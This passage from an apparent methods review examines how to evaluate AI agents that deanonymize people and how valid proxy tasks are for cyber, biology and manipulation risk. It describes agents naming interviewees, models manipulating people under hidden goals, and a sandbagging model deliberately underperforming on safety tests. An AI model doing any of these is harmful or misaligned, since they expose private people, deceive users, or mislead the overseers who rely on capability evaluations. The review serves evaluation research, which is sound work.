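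A straight line is also not the only reasonable choice. *Expanding the attack surface* (2022) describes an attack that recognises people from their movements or their grocery shopping. Its accuracy also fell slowly as the dataset grew, but the decline fitted a cubic in the logarithm of N. A cubic and a straight line can look almost the same over the measured range and be far apart at 100 million. In *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025) start instead from a statistical model of how matching works, with two adjustable parameters. They use results from small experiments to forecast the share of people a technique would identify correctly in a full population. They present the method as a way to expose techniques that do well in the laboratory and may fail at scale. Fitting their model to the Hacker News measurements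 would show how much the 27.4% depends on assuming a straight line.

It would also help to know how low the true figure could be. In *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) estimated that four known points would single out 93% of people in a location dataset of 60 million, but the lower bound they proved was only 22%. With five points, the lower bound rose to 87%. A reader given only the 93% estimate would not know how much weaker the guarantee was for four points than for five. The extrapolations for Hacker News and Reddit have no such lower bound.

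Lermen and colleagues also vary only one difficulty at a time. When they enlarge the pool, every query still has a match, and when they make matches rarer, the pool stays at 10,000. A real attacker would face a large pool and rare matches together, which compound each other. Suppose each wrong candidate has a one in ten billion chance of passing the threshold, independently of the others. With 10,000 candidates, the FPIR is then one in a million, the rate needed above for 90% precision. With a million candidates, it is one in 10,000, and precision falls to about 8%, even if recall stays at 9%. The attacker could raise the threshold to compensate, but would then find fewer people.

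### Whether false-positive rates carry over to real profiles

Lermen and colleagues' argument that the rate of wrong guesses carries over to real attacks can be set out in five steps:

1. A well-calibrated attacker guesses only when the evidence is strong and otherwise abstains.
2. Real profiles usually contain less evidence than test profiles, so the attacker will abstain on them more often.
3. Nothing about real profiles makes a wrong candidate look more convincing than it would in the test.
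4. The rate of wrong guesses is therefore no higher on real profiles than in the test.
5. When the attacker does make a guess, it is therefore likely to be right, whatever the setting.

Wen and Li could check whether attackers are well calibrated because their agents labelled each name they proposed with a confidence level. For the six strongest combinations of model and settings with web search, keeping only names labelled "High" or "Very High" raised precision from 18–45% to 89–97%. So a model's own confidence can be a very good filter, but the accuracy of each label varies between models. For those six combinations, names labelled "Very High" were right 7 to 22 percentage points more often than names labelled "High". For Gemini 3.1 Pro the gap was 53 points, with 97% of its "Very High" names correct and only 44% of its "High" ones. An attacker who found that one model's "High" names were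 reliable and then switched to Gemini 3.1 Pro would be wrong about more than half of the names it labelled "High".

Wen and Li also removed web search from some of the models, which is a fair test of whether a model abstains when it has less evidence. Two models behaved as Lermen and colleagues' argument requires, but DeepSeek-V4 Flash did not. The share of interviews for which Kimi K3 gave a confident answer fell from 39.4% to 12.3%, and for GLM-5.3 Flash it fell from 35.2% to 5.6%, while more than 93% of their confident names were still correct. DeepSeek-V4 Flash proposed far fewer names without search, 440 instead of 2,087, but it labelled 60.5% of them as confident, up from 14.9%. Its number of confident names therefore fell only from roughly 310 to 270, and the precision of its "Very High" names fell from 99% to 55%.

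Calibration therefore depends on the model and the set-up. A careful attacker would measure it in advance on people whose identities are known. But the measurement has to match the conditions of the real attack, including how much evidence real targets leave behind, which nobody knows.

The same data give some support to the claim that wrong candidates look no more convincing on harder profiles. When the agents confidently named someone, they were right 90% of the time for professors but only 48% of the time for actors. They correctly identified 51% of professors and 6% of actors, which works out to about six confident wrong names per 100 interviews for professors and between six and seven for actors. The rate of wrong names hardly changed between the easiest group and the hardest, as Lermen and colleagues would predict.

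The same figures show that the last step of the argument fails. Wrong guesses stayed steady while right ones became much rarer, so the share of confident names that were right fell from nine in ten for professors to about half for actors. An attacker who assumed that the accuracy for professors also held for actors would accuse many innocent people.

The results from Lermen and colleagues' own web-search agent give less support to a steady rate. The agent named the wrong person for 7% of the Hacker News users, 20% of the Reddit users who posted in academic forums, and 3% of those who had posted their résumés. The two Reddit sets contain only 25 and 36 people, so part of the spread is probably chance. But academics may also have more near-doubles online, such as colleagues with the same speciality at the same university.

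All these rates are false match rates, measured on people who could be found. When matches are rare, precision depends almost entirely on the FPIR, which neither AgentDoxx nor the Hacker News web-search test measured. The only direct evidence comes from the 5,000 unmatched Reddit users, who all had at least 200 comments over three years or more. That history gives a model plenty of detail for ruling out a wrong candidate. When an account is short and vague, the model has less detail to use, and a calibrated model would abstain, but one that behaved like DeepSeek-V4 Flash without search might not.

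Evaluators could measure the FPIR of a web-search agent by giving it interviews with people who don't exist. They could write these interviews with Wen and Li's procedure, changing only the list of attributes from a real one to an invented one. Any name the agent returned would be an error. At the $1 to $4 per person that Lermen and colleagues paid, testing 3,000 invented people would cost $3,000 to $12,000, and an error-free run would put the FPIR below about 0.1%. Putting it below one in a million would cost at least $3 million.

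## Confirming identifications when nobody holds the answers

People who search for treatment for an embarrassing illness or complain anonymously about an employer usually don't tell researchers who they are. To test a system on their writing, an evaluator can have the system propose a name and then look for independent evidence that the name is right, such as a staff page that mentions the same unusual job. Ko and colleagues call the number of cases confirmed this way a confirmed linkage count.

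The researchers' test on AOL search histories shows how little a count of confirmed cases reveals about everyone else. They started with histories of more than 200 queries that mentioned locations, and used a language model to remove the histories of people who had searched for their own names or pasted in a résumé. From the rest they chose 40 that kept returning to the same places, jobs, institutions or niche interests. An agent inferred a rough profile from each history and searched the web for a person who fitted it, which led to the 10 confirmed cases mentioned earlier.

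Even if all 10 identifications are right, the agent's recall could be anywhere from 25%, if all 40 people could have been found, to 100%, if the other 30 left no public trace. The error rate is also unknown because of the unconfirmed names. Since the researchers picked these 40 histories for their clues, even a known success rate would overstate the risk to AOL users in general.

### Four studies of the same interviews

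In December 2025, Anthropic published partly redacted interviews that an AI system had conducted with 1,000 people from the general workforce, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs. Four groups of researchers have since tried to identify the interviewees, all without a list of names.

In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) studied the interviews with the scientists. A model picked out 24 interviews that mentioned at least one publication, and an agent searched the web for each publication and rated its confidence in every candidate. Seven interviews received a "very high" rating. Li compared the transcripts with the publications and accepted six. In the seventh, the interviewee's main project was probably still under review, and the agent had found other papers by mostly the same authors. The six accepted matches are to publications, so they single out a person when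 there is one author, as with a thesis, but a paper with five authors leaves five possible interviewees.

Lermen and colleagues obtained 11 names for 33 scientists and rejected two after noticing that the transcripts contradicted the named people's academic profiles. They estimate that they identified "at least" 9 of the 125 scientists, but some of the names they accepted could also be wrong, so the true number could be lower.

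Ko and colleagues confirmed the identities of six scientists, mostly by matching descriptions of research methods to papers. In one case, the agent found nearly the same phrasing on a researcher's public profile. Ko and colleagues can't tell whether these are the same six people Li found, because neither study disclosed the names.

Wen and Li (the same Li) used GPT-5.4-mini to search for all 1,250 interviewees. The first pass gave a confident answer for 124 interviews, but in 60 of these the agent found only Anthropic's dataset, and in three it found a business. That left 61 named people. Rerunning the 60 interviews produced 11 more, and a separate search for works that matched the interviews added one. The researchers ran the search up to four times for each of these 73 interviews and kept the 43 matches where the same person came up in at least three runs, with high confidence in at least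 two.

| Study | Interviews searched | Confirmed | Basis for confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 scientists who mentioned a publication | 6 | Li compared transcript and publication |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 scientists who discussed past research | 9 | The researchers judged each match by hand |
| Ko and colleagues | Scientists, number not stated | 6 | Several clues agreed with public evidence |
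| Wen and Li | All 1,250 interviewees | 43 | Repeated runs named the same person |

Dividing the confirmed cases by the interviews searched gives 25% for Li, 27% for Lermen and colleagues, and 3.4% for Wen and Li. Much of the difference comes from the denominators, because the first two studies had already set aside scientists who said little about their research. Out of all 125 scientists, the first two rates would be 4.8% and 7.2%. The percentages still aren't directly comparable, since the studies used different agents and different standards of confirmation, and Li counted publications. The counts can't be added either, because the three studies of scientists may overlap and may have found anywhere from 9 to 21 different people.

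### Circular confirmation

Suppose an interviewee says that she studies deep-sea snails, trained in Norway and used to be a physicist. An agent finds a marine biologist who fits all three details. A reviewer rereads the transcript, sees that the details match and confirms the name. But the agent chose this biologist because the details matched, so they would match even if she were the wrong person.

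How much a check adds depends on how often wrong names pass it:

odds that the name is right after the check = odds before × (s / f),

where s is the share of right names that pass and f is the share of wrong names that pass. Say half of an agent's names are right, and 95% of the right ones pass. If 80% of the wrong names also pass, because the agent selected them to fit, a confirmed name has only a 54% chance of being right. If the reviewer instead checks a fact the agent never saw, and only 5% of wrong names pass, the chance rises to 95%.

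Li's review covered research methods, results, timelines and the make-up of the team. It partly repeated the agent's work, because the agent had already noted how each publication did and did not fit the transcript. The review still had some value, because a human reader can catch a misreading and a long transcript contains details the agent never used in its search. Looking for contradictions, as Lermen and colleagues did, is often more informative, because some detail will probably not fit the wrong person, though a vague transcript has few details to check.

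Wen and Li's repeated runs address a different problem. The same agent may find different people each time it searches, and repeating the search filters out unstable answers. But if only one snail biologist has a detailed web page, the agent may name her in all four runs even though it interviewed nobody and has no other reason to prefer her. Wen and Li call the 43 matches "verified" but make clear that this only means the matches passed the protocol.

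Researchers who know who could be in the data can check an identification against evidence outside the text. Ko and colleagues had 1,916 ChatGPT sessions from at most 12 people in their own group. They selected 30 conversations with private details, masked the direct identifiers and gave them to an agent with web search. They confirmed one identification, and the person was a member of the group. An agent choosing at random from everyone online would almost never name one of those 12 people, so this check is much stronger than rereading the conversations.

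However, the membership list is better at confirming the group than the individual. The conversations contained clues about the users' affiliation and research topics, which could have led the agent to the group's web page. A name picked at random from the group's 12 members would always pass the check but would be right only one time in 12. The agent did match events in the logs to the named member's public career history, which is evidence for that member over the others. But the researchers can't confirm that the agent chose the right member, because they don't know which user wrote which session. If the identification is correct, it represents at least 8% of the users rather than 3%, because at most 12 people wrote the 30 conversations.

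### When someone else holds the records

Sometimes researchers trying to identify people in a dataset have no answer key, but the organisation that supplied the data does. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires Alphabet, Google's parent company, to share anonymised search data with competing search engines. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues, 2026) reports attempts to attach names to a sample of this data. Alphabet funded the study and checked the proposed names, but did not design or carry out the attempts.

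The team compiled profiles of 98,501 people from public sources such as conference programmes. With help from Google's Gemini, they looked for searches that each person might have made. For example, someone at a conference might look up services in their home town. The team proposed matches for 1,972 people, and Alphabet compared each proposed name with the name on the account. A match counted as correct if at least one of the short search sessions assigned to the person was theirs.

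| | Right | Wrong | Unclear | Researchers' main estimate of share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed the final match | 16 | 84 | 73 | 11.3% |
| No final human review | 77 | 1,034 | 688 | 5.2% |
| All proposed matches | 93 | 1,118 | 761 | 5.7% |

(The main estimate leaves out matches for which Alphabet could not settle any of the sessions.)

Human review roughly doubled the share of matches that were correct, but most of the matches that Alphabet could confirm or rule out were still wrong. If the team had counted every match it proposed, it would have reported identifying 2.0% of its targets, about 21 times the confirmed figure of 0.094%. This error rate doesn't apply to the Anthropic interviews, because each search session held at most three records and an interview contains far more connected detail. But it is a strong reason not to treat a plausible match as a confirmed one.

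Even Alphabet's records couldn't reliably confirm every identification. Many of the unclear cases came from people who were not signed in. An account name also doesn't prove who typed a search, since people share devices and accounts.

Other data can give a very different result. *Identifying Participants in the Personal Genome Project by Name (A Re-identification Experiment)* (2013) proposed 241 names for participants in a public genetics project, using voter lists, public records and names left inside documents. The project's staff scored 84% of the names as correct, or up to 97% if they allowed for nicknames. An evaluator therefore can't apply one dataset's error rate to another.

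### Making a check more independent

An evaluator without access to such records can hold back part of the evidence. Before the agent starts, the evaluator might remove the passage in which an interviewee describes her previous job, then compare that passage with the career of the person the agent names. The remaining text shouldn't suggest the withheld fact. If it shows that the interviewee is a marine biologist, for example, confirming that the named person has worked at sea would add little. The agent will probably identify fewer people with less text, but each confirmation will be stronger evidence that the identification is correct.

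*A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023) uses additional facts in a similar way. Its simulated attacker links reconstructed census records to named people by their block, sex and age. The study calls these links "putative" and confirms them only if the person's race and ethnicity also agree with the Census Bureau's confidential records. The attack's precision is the share of putative links that are confirmed. An outside attacker couldn't calculate this without the confidential records.

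Blind review would counter reviewers' tendency to favour a name that has already been proposed. The evaluator could show a reviewer the transcript alongside profiles of the agent's candidate and several similar people, without revealing which one the agent chose. Some sets of profiles should contain only decoys, so that "none of these" is sometimes the best answer. If reviewers often choose a decoy, the transcript probably doesn't contain enough evidence to confirm anyone.

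Selvam and Ghosh used lookalikes in this way to test models, but not human reviewers. They cite *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*, a US Supreme Court case, as an example of a dispute over false matches from screening people by name alone. Even with decoys, a reviewer may choose the closest stranger if the real interviewee has no online profile.

The person concerned can provide the most direct confirmation. After AOL released its users' search histories in 2006, *New York Times* journalists identified one user from her queries, and she confirmed that the searches were hers. But contacting people who have not agreed to take part may reveal a private history to the wrong person, or alert the user that a stranger has identified her. An evaluator could instead recruit volunteers who agree in advance to let an agent try to identify them from their anonymous writing, and to say afterwards whether it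 succeeded. The volunteers should not supply the clues, because the test would then show what someone with those details could do, which may be much more than a stranger could. d'Entremont and colleagues describe a case in which a participant in UK Biobank, a health research database, gave journalists personal information that they used to locate her record.

An organisation that holds the names could also confirm results without exposing individuals. Alphabet returned only totals for batches of at least ten proposed matches, as the study's ethics approval required. The team therefore couldn't learn which clues had led to correct names, or whether its reviewers' confidence scores were reliable. Li sent Anthropic several proposed identifications from the interviews for verification. Anthropic replied that participants had consented to public release and that redaction was "an additional courtesy,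 not a privacy safeguard". Li reports no confirmation of the names.

### Why 3.4% and 48% are so far apart

Wen and Li's best-performing model identified 48.3% of the people in AgentDoxx, 14 times the 3.4% they verified in the real interviews. Correct matches rejected by their protocol could explain only a small part of this gap, because only 73 real interviews reached the repeated runs. Even if all 73 names were right, the verified share would rise only to 5.8%. Any other missed identifications would have to involve names the agent gave with low confidence or never proposed.

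The two figures also come from different models and scoring rules. AgentDoxx gives credit for a correct name at any level of confidence, while the search of the real interviews mostly considered only confident answers. In AgentDoxx, Kimi K3 gave a confident answer for 39.4% of interviews and GPT-5 Mini with minimal reasoning for 11.1%. GPT-5.4-mini, which searched the real interviews, was not tested on AgentDoxx. If it behaved like one of those two models, the rates of confident answers on AgentDoxx and the real interviews would differ by a factor of about two to seven. This comparison is rough because some of those answers would be wrong, but it suggests that the choice of model and scoring rule could account for much of the gap.

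Differences in the people and the texts probably explain much of the rest. Everyone in AgentDoxx had a web page with usable details, whereas four-fifths of the real interviewees came from the general workforce and may have left much less for an agent to find. Wen and Li verified a larger share of the scientists than of the other two groups, and scientists have publications that an agent can find.

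The real interviewees had also been advised not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous, and Anthropic then redacted some of what they said. The model that wrote the AgentDoxx interviews was instead told to include as many of the person's attributes as it naturally could. Wen and Li acknowledge that their analysis doesn't separate the effects of occupation, specific details and online presence.

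Running GPT-5.4-mini with the same repeated-run protocol on AgentDoxx would help separate these explanations. The identities in AgentDoxx are known, so an evaluator could count how many correct names the protocol rejects and how many wrong ones it accepts. If the protocol accepted the correct name for only 5% of the invented interviews, the model and the protocol would explain most of the gap. If it did so for 40%, the main reason would be that the people in AgentDoxx are easier to find or that their interviews reveal more.

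## Proxy tasks and what makes them valid

With a synthetic split or a planted identity, the evaluator knows the correct answer, and the system still does the task the evaluator cares about, which is identifying somebody. These methods don't work for testing whether a language model could help an amateur shut down a water company, because the evaluator can't let anyone try. The evaluator has to use a proxy instead, a harmless or measurable task whose result serves as evidence about the harmful one. For example, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) proposes capture-the-flag exercises as proxies for finding and exploiting flaws in critical national infrastructure.

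These exercises are easy to score. The hard part is showing that the score is evidence about a different task that nobody has run.

### Three kinds of validity

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the conclusion drawn from a score, so a test can be valid for one conclusion and not for another.

A test has construct validity if its score reflects the ability it is meant to measure. Kearns (2025) takes this condition from psychology in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Suppose a phishing test has graders rate deceptive emails written by different models. If the graders mostly reward good grammar, the test measures writing, and the top-scoring model may be no better than the others at deceiving people.

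A test has predictive validity if its scores forecast the outcome of interest, which *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) takes to be performance in real deployment. A hacking exercise would have it if criminals broke into more networks with the models that scored highest. A test can have predictive validity without construct validity. The phishing test might forecast real thefts fairly well while measuring only grammar, as long as better-written emails fool more people. Evaluators also depend on predictive validity when they use attitudes as a proxy for action, or clicks as a proxy for fraud.

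External validity means that a result holds for other people and settings. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) studied 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Some discussed a question of public policy, finance or health with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, and the others read information cards. The model's influence differed significantly between countries and between topics. Testing it only on Americans discussing finance would therefore be a poor basis for predicting how it would influence Indians discussing health.

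Consistent scores establish none of this, because a benchmark can produce them while leaving out much of the ability its designers meant to measure (*EvalSafetyGap*, 2026).

### What the inference needs

An evaluator who uses the hacking exercises to draw conclusions about an attack on the water company has to defend three premises. The exercises must use the same skills as the attack, success on them must track success in the attack, and they must not leave out a step that decides whether the attack works.

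Experts can support the claim about skills by breaking past attacks into steps and comparing each step with the exercises. The evaluator should also read how the model solved the exercises, as Milner and colleagues did, to rule out remembered solutions. Goemans and colleagues warn that evaluators may have a commercial incentive to pick tasks the system does badly on, so outsiders should check the selection.

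Tracking is harder to establish. An evaluator could show that models with high scores on the exercises also do well on other safe hacking tasks, but larger models tend to do better at almost everything. Kearns found that when researchers apply standard psychological models to benchmark scores, the "ability" they extract often reflects little more than the model's size. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) cites a related finding, that rankings on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability. Two tests can therefore correlate across models without requiring any of the same specific skills. It would be more informative to compare models of similar general ability, or to train one model on the exercises and check whether it also improves on the other tasks.

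If an evaluation leaves out one step of an attack, its results can greatly overstate the chance that the whole attack succeeds. Suppose an attack has four tested steps that each succeed 80% of the time, independently. The chance of completing all four is about 41%. If a fifth, untested step succeeds 1% of the time, the chance of completing the whole attack is about 0.4%. For the water company, that step might be staying unnoticed in the network for a month. An evaluator can look for such steps by studying where real attackers failed, or by rehearsing the whole attack on a replica.

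Testing every step separately still may not be enough. Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that "warranted links don't automatically make a warranted chain." Suppose one study shows that a model finds flaws in practice programs, and another shows that amateurs can break into a test network when told about a flaw. If experts wrote the flaw reports in the second study, neither study shows what amateurs would do with the model's reports, which may be vaguer or wrong. The evaluator needs a further study in which amateurs receive the model's reports.

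### A laboratory trial and the written tests before it

Biology is one of the few fields where a written proxy can be compared with one closer to the real activity. By 2025, the best model outscored 94% of expert virologists on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, then found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate on written and computer-based tasks as novices with only the internet. The novices with models also outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that experts had taken.

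*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading language models, with the models' safety filters switched off. The novices worked in a laboratory on five harmless tasks that together modelled a process with possible harmful uses. Nobody taught them the techniques, and the staff who assessed their work didn't know which group each novice was in.

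The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Because so few people finished, the researchers also pooled results from all the tasks to estimate the effect on a typical task.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 57 | 153 |
| Tasks | Written and computer-based | Hands-on laboratory work |
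| Time | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | 39 four-hour sessions over 8 weeks |
| Outcome | Accuracy | Completing a task |
| Result with models, divided by result without | 4.16 | 1.42 |
| 95% interval | 2.63–6.87 | 0.74–2.62 |

The two ratios aren't strictly comparable, because one is based on accuracy on questions and the other on completion of tasks. But the studies used largely the same generation of models, and anyone who had used the written result to predict the laboratory result would have expected far too much. Experts and experienced forecasters also expected too much, predicting that 27% of people with models and 12% of people without them would complete the core tasks.

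The trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks, so it doesn't show that the models were useless. People with models tended to get further through the steps even when they didn't finish. The pooled estimate makes a more than 2.6-fold effect on a typical task unlikely, but it is compatible with a doubling or with no effect.

One explanation for the gap is that written tests don't measure manual skill. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which is consistent with this, since videos can show techniques that are hard to describe in text. Hong and colleagues also suggest that novices may not know what to ask or may not recognise a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem in their written tasks, where models alone often outperformed novices using them.

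A later analysis, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), attributes more of the failure to the models. It examined a planning step that the novices did entirely on a computer. The trial had counted 56 of 60 people with language models as passing this step. When the researchers checked what people used in their final attempts, only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and models had frequently given incorrect advice. Twelve people went on to complete the task. The original count implied a 21% success rate for the manual part, but the rate could be as high as 12 out of 29, or 41%. The 29 may have been unusually able, so 41% is probably too high for the whole group.

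This matters for how to repair the proxy. If lack of manual skill was the only obstacle, no written test could have forecast the result. If bad advice was a large part of it, a written test could have come closer by using questions that novices typed instead of ones that experts phrased. The bad advice also makes the trial a poor guide to current models, because Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, helped carry out this analysis. Mak and other scientists there argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) that inexperience in the laboratory was never a dependable barrier.

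The laboratory tasks were also proxies, though closer ones than some that developers still use. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's model had to carry out simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms. This test is a valid proxy only if its results carry over from a simulated laboratory to a real one and from harmless organisms to dangerous ones.

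### Measuring how similar two tasks are

Vaccaro and colleagues propose a systematic way to decide how far a proxy's result extends. They are interested in uplift, the improvement that AI gives a person, which they measure as

U = performance with AI / performance without AI.

Experts would first describe every task with a list of numbers. The example list has 18, covering the thinking, knowledge and resources a task requires and its risks, such as how easily others could detect it. Tasks with similar numbers count as close. Before anyone used a proxy to draw conclusions about a distant, dangerous task, the proxy would have to predict results on nearby tasks with an out-of-sample R² above, for instance, 0.25. An R² of 0.25 means that the predictions account for a quarter of the variation in results, and "out-of-sample" means that those results were not used to fit the predictions.

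An R² of 0.25 is a low bar. Typical prediction error is proportional to √(1 − R²), so at that level it is only 13% smaller than the error from guessing the average every time. The paper's appendix sets an even lower bar, a correlation of 0.25 between uplift on the proxy and uplift on the target, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.06 and an error only 3% smaller than guessing the average.

The appendix also requires researchers to measure uplift on the target task. They can do that when the proxy and the target are both safe, but they need proxies for targets that are too dangerous to test directly.

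A worked example pairs the design of a harmless laboratory protocol with a plan for acquiring materials that have dangerous uses, and rates both tasks from 0 to 1 on the 18 features. The ratings differ by 0.4 to 0.6 on the four features describing risk, but by no more than 0.2 on the 14 describing thinking, knowledge and resources. The overall similarity is still 0.78 because the formula combines all 18 features into a single number. That score corresponds to an 88% chance that the proxy is valid.

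Vaccaro and colleagues say they assumed the values behind the 88% for illustration. The same values would give two tasks with zero similarity a 68% chance, so researchers should fit the curve to data before using it. The useful part of the proposal is that researchers would have to publish how they rated the tasks and then check their predictions, whereas now they often just assert that a proxy is relevant.

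### Whether safe tasks can vouch for a dangerous one

If a proxy predicts results on 30 other harmless tasks, that gives some evidence about how well it would predict results on the dangerous task. A proxy that couldn't predict results on similar harmless tasks would be a poor choice for predicting less similar ones, so the test can rule out poor proxies.

Passing is weaker evidence, because all 30 tasks are harmless and so don't show whether the proxy predicts harmful ones. Reynolds compares this kind of problem to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far fits both the hypothesis that emeralds are green and the hypothesis that they are "grue", meaning green if examined before some future date and blue otherwise. Similarly, 30 successful predictions fit both "this proxy predicts laboratory tasks" and "this proxy predicts harmless laboratory tasks", and adding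 another hundred harmless tasks wouldn't distinguish between them.

Background knowledge can support the inference from a safe proxy task to the dangerous task it stands for. Pipetting takes the same skill whatever the liquid is for, so there is little reason to expect people to lose that skill when they intend harm. Other conditions do change, since the model may refuse to help, suppliers may turn down an order, the attacker has to work in secret and may be afraid, and a human victim may resist. An evaluator can introduce several of these conditions into safe tasks one at a time, for example by leaving the model's safety filters on or by having a mock supplier reject suspicious orders. If the proxy still predicts performance well, fewer differences remain that could make it fail to predict performance on the dangerous task. Some differences, such as the fear of prison, will always remain,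 so testing on safe tasks can reduce how much evaluators have to infer but can't remove the need for inference.

### Manipulation in one task and another

For manipulation, results from one safe task often don't generalize even to another safe task. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, tested six leading models in five settings, mostly with other models as their counterparts. The models argued for a false claim in front of a jury, answered a buyer's questions about a product that might have defects, negotiated, played a game about contributing to a shared fund, and took part in a hiring-style committee while secretly favouring one candidate.

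For each task, the researchers ranked the six models by how much each manipulated when its instructions permitted it. They then compared the rankings for each pair of tasks. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order, and 0 no relationship. The correlation averaged 0.055 over the ten pairs and was negative for four of them. The model that manipulated most in the debate manipulated least in the sales task.

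With only six models, a correlation between two tasks would have to reach about 0.89 to stand out clearly from chance. No positive correlation exceeded 0.55, so the individual pairs are weak evidence. The average across pairs is better evidence, and it makes a strong general tendency to manipulate unlikely, though a weak one could still exist.

The pattern of causes did carry over. In tasks where a model could misstate facts, such as the debate and the sales task, the difficulty of succeeding honestly had the largest effect. In tasks where it could misrepresent what it would do, instructions or rewards mattered more. Zaman and colleagues correctly predicted that a sixth task, sorting a user's email under orders to bury certain topics, would follow the second pattern. But although the debate and the sales task share a pattern, their model rankings had a correlation of −0.54. A proxy can therefore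 show what makes manipulation more likely without reliably predicting which model will manipulate most.

These rankings reflect what models did, which depends on willingness as well as ability. Claude Opus 4.7 buried almost no emails under any instructions, so its results reveal little about how well it could have buried them. Rankings of ability might carry over better, since general capability helps with many tasks. Frequent manipulation also isn't necessarily effective. Akbulut and colleagues found that how often their model used manipulative techniques didn't consistently predict whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour.

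### When a proxy sets a limit

A proxy task that can't predict performance on a harmful task may still put a bound on it. Whether that bound is upper or lower depends on how the proxy's demands compare with those of the harmful task.

| Demands of the proxy | Example | What the result can support |
|---|---|---|
| The harmful task needs everything the proxy needs | Finding an obvious flaw in a short program | Failure suggests that the attack is out of reach (upper bound) |
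| The proxy needs everything the harmful task needs | Breaking into a full replica of the company's network, with its defences active | Success suggests that the attack is within reach (lower bound) |
| Each needs something the other doesn't | A typical capture-the-flag exercise | Neither |

The typical exercise is easier than a real attack because its designer guarantees that a flaw exists, but harder because the rules forbid tricking an employee into revealing a password. A model's score therefore sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on its ability to carry out a real attack.

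Upper bounds are the basis of what *Safety Cases* (2024) calls an inability argument, in which a developer shows that a system is safe because it can't do the harmful thing. The argument fails if the evaluator got less out of the model than an attacker would. Goemans and colleagues distinguish lack of effort by the evaluator, such as poor prompts or missing tools, from sandbagging, in which the model deliberately underperforms. They recommend training the model on successful examples and setting the danger threshold low enough to leave a margin. The bound is also no longer valid once someone improves the model or gives it better tools.

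The laboratory trial gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on real misuse. The organisers supplied the equipment and materials and simplified some of the work, which made the tasks easier than a real project. But the participants were novices working alone to a deadline, and an attacker might have more skill, more time and a newer model. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

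An easy proxy can give correct upper bounds on success at the harmful task and still understate uplift. Suppose 60% of people complete the proxy without AI and 80% with it, an uplift of 1.3. On the harder, harmful task, 1% might succeed without AI and 8% with it, an uplift of 8. The proxy's uplift is far too low because when 60% succeed unaided, no amount of help can raise the ratio above 1.67. Readers can't see this limit from the ratio alone, so evaluators need to report both groups' success rates beside it.

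## Measuring persuasion without knowing what people would have believed

Evaluators can test persuasion directly on volunteers, because changing someone's mind about a transport policy does little harm. They can't observe what each volunteer would have believed without the conversation, so they use random assignment to estimate an average effect. Random assignment makes the volunteers who talk to a chatbot and those who don't similar on average beforehand, so the second group's beliefs show roughly what the first group would have believed.

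In their study of Gemini 3 Pro, Akbulut and colleagues asked participants to rate their support for a policy from 0 to 100. They then randomly assigned participants to discuss the policy with the model or read a set of cards, and randomly chose which side the model or cards took. Among participants who met arguments against their initial view, 174 of the 553 who read cards crossed the midpoint of the scale (31.5%), compared with 232 of the 508 who talked to a model with a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate (45.7%). The model therefore changed people's side 14.2 percentage points more often than the cards did, or between about 8 and 20 points more often after allowing for sampling error.

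Nobody can tell which of the 232 people changed sides because of the model, since some would have done so after reading the cards. The table shows two imaginary populations of 1,000 people that would each produce these percentages.

| How a person would respond | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Changes sides after either | 315 | 0 |
| Changes sides only after the model | 142 | 457 |
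| Changes sides only after the cards | 0 | 315 |
| Changes sides after neither | 543 | 228 |
| **Total who would change after the model** | 457 | 457 |
| **Total who would change after the cards** | 315 | 315 |

In population A, the model convinces 142 people whom the cards would not have convinced. In population B, it convinces 457 such people but fails to convince 315 whom the cards would have convinced. An evaluator can't tell these populations apart from the experiment, because each person gets only one of the two treatments. Population B is far-fetched, but a milder mixture is plausible, since the same argument can convince one person and irritate another. An evaluator can estimate separate averages for groups defined in advance, such as older people or those with strong opinions, but can't infer a label for any one member.

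The size of an effect also depends on what the control group does. The cards were one-sided too, so the 14.2 points measure the model's advantage over one-sided reading, not over no intervention. In the health part of the study, 50% of people who talked to the model became much firmer in the preference they already leaned towards, compared with 58% of those who read cards. The cards, which looked like reviews from a focus group, may have been more convincing, so the lower figure doesn't show that the model weakened anyone's preference. A study whose control group chats about something unrelated would probably find a larger effect for the same model.

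### How close an outcome is to real influence

Random assignment makes a comparison fair, but the evaluator still has to choose which outcome to compare. The outcomes used range from a reader's opinion of a message to life-changing decisions.

| Outcome | Example | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Rated persuasiveness | A reader grades an argument from 1 to 5 | Whether anybody changed their mind |
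| Stated attitude | A person rates their support for a policy before and after a chat | Whether the change is sincere, lasts or affects what they do |
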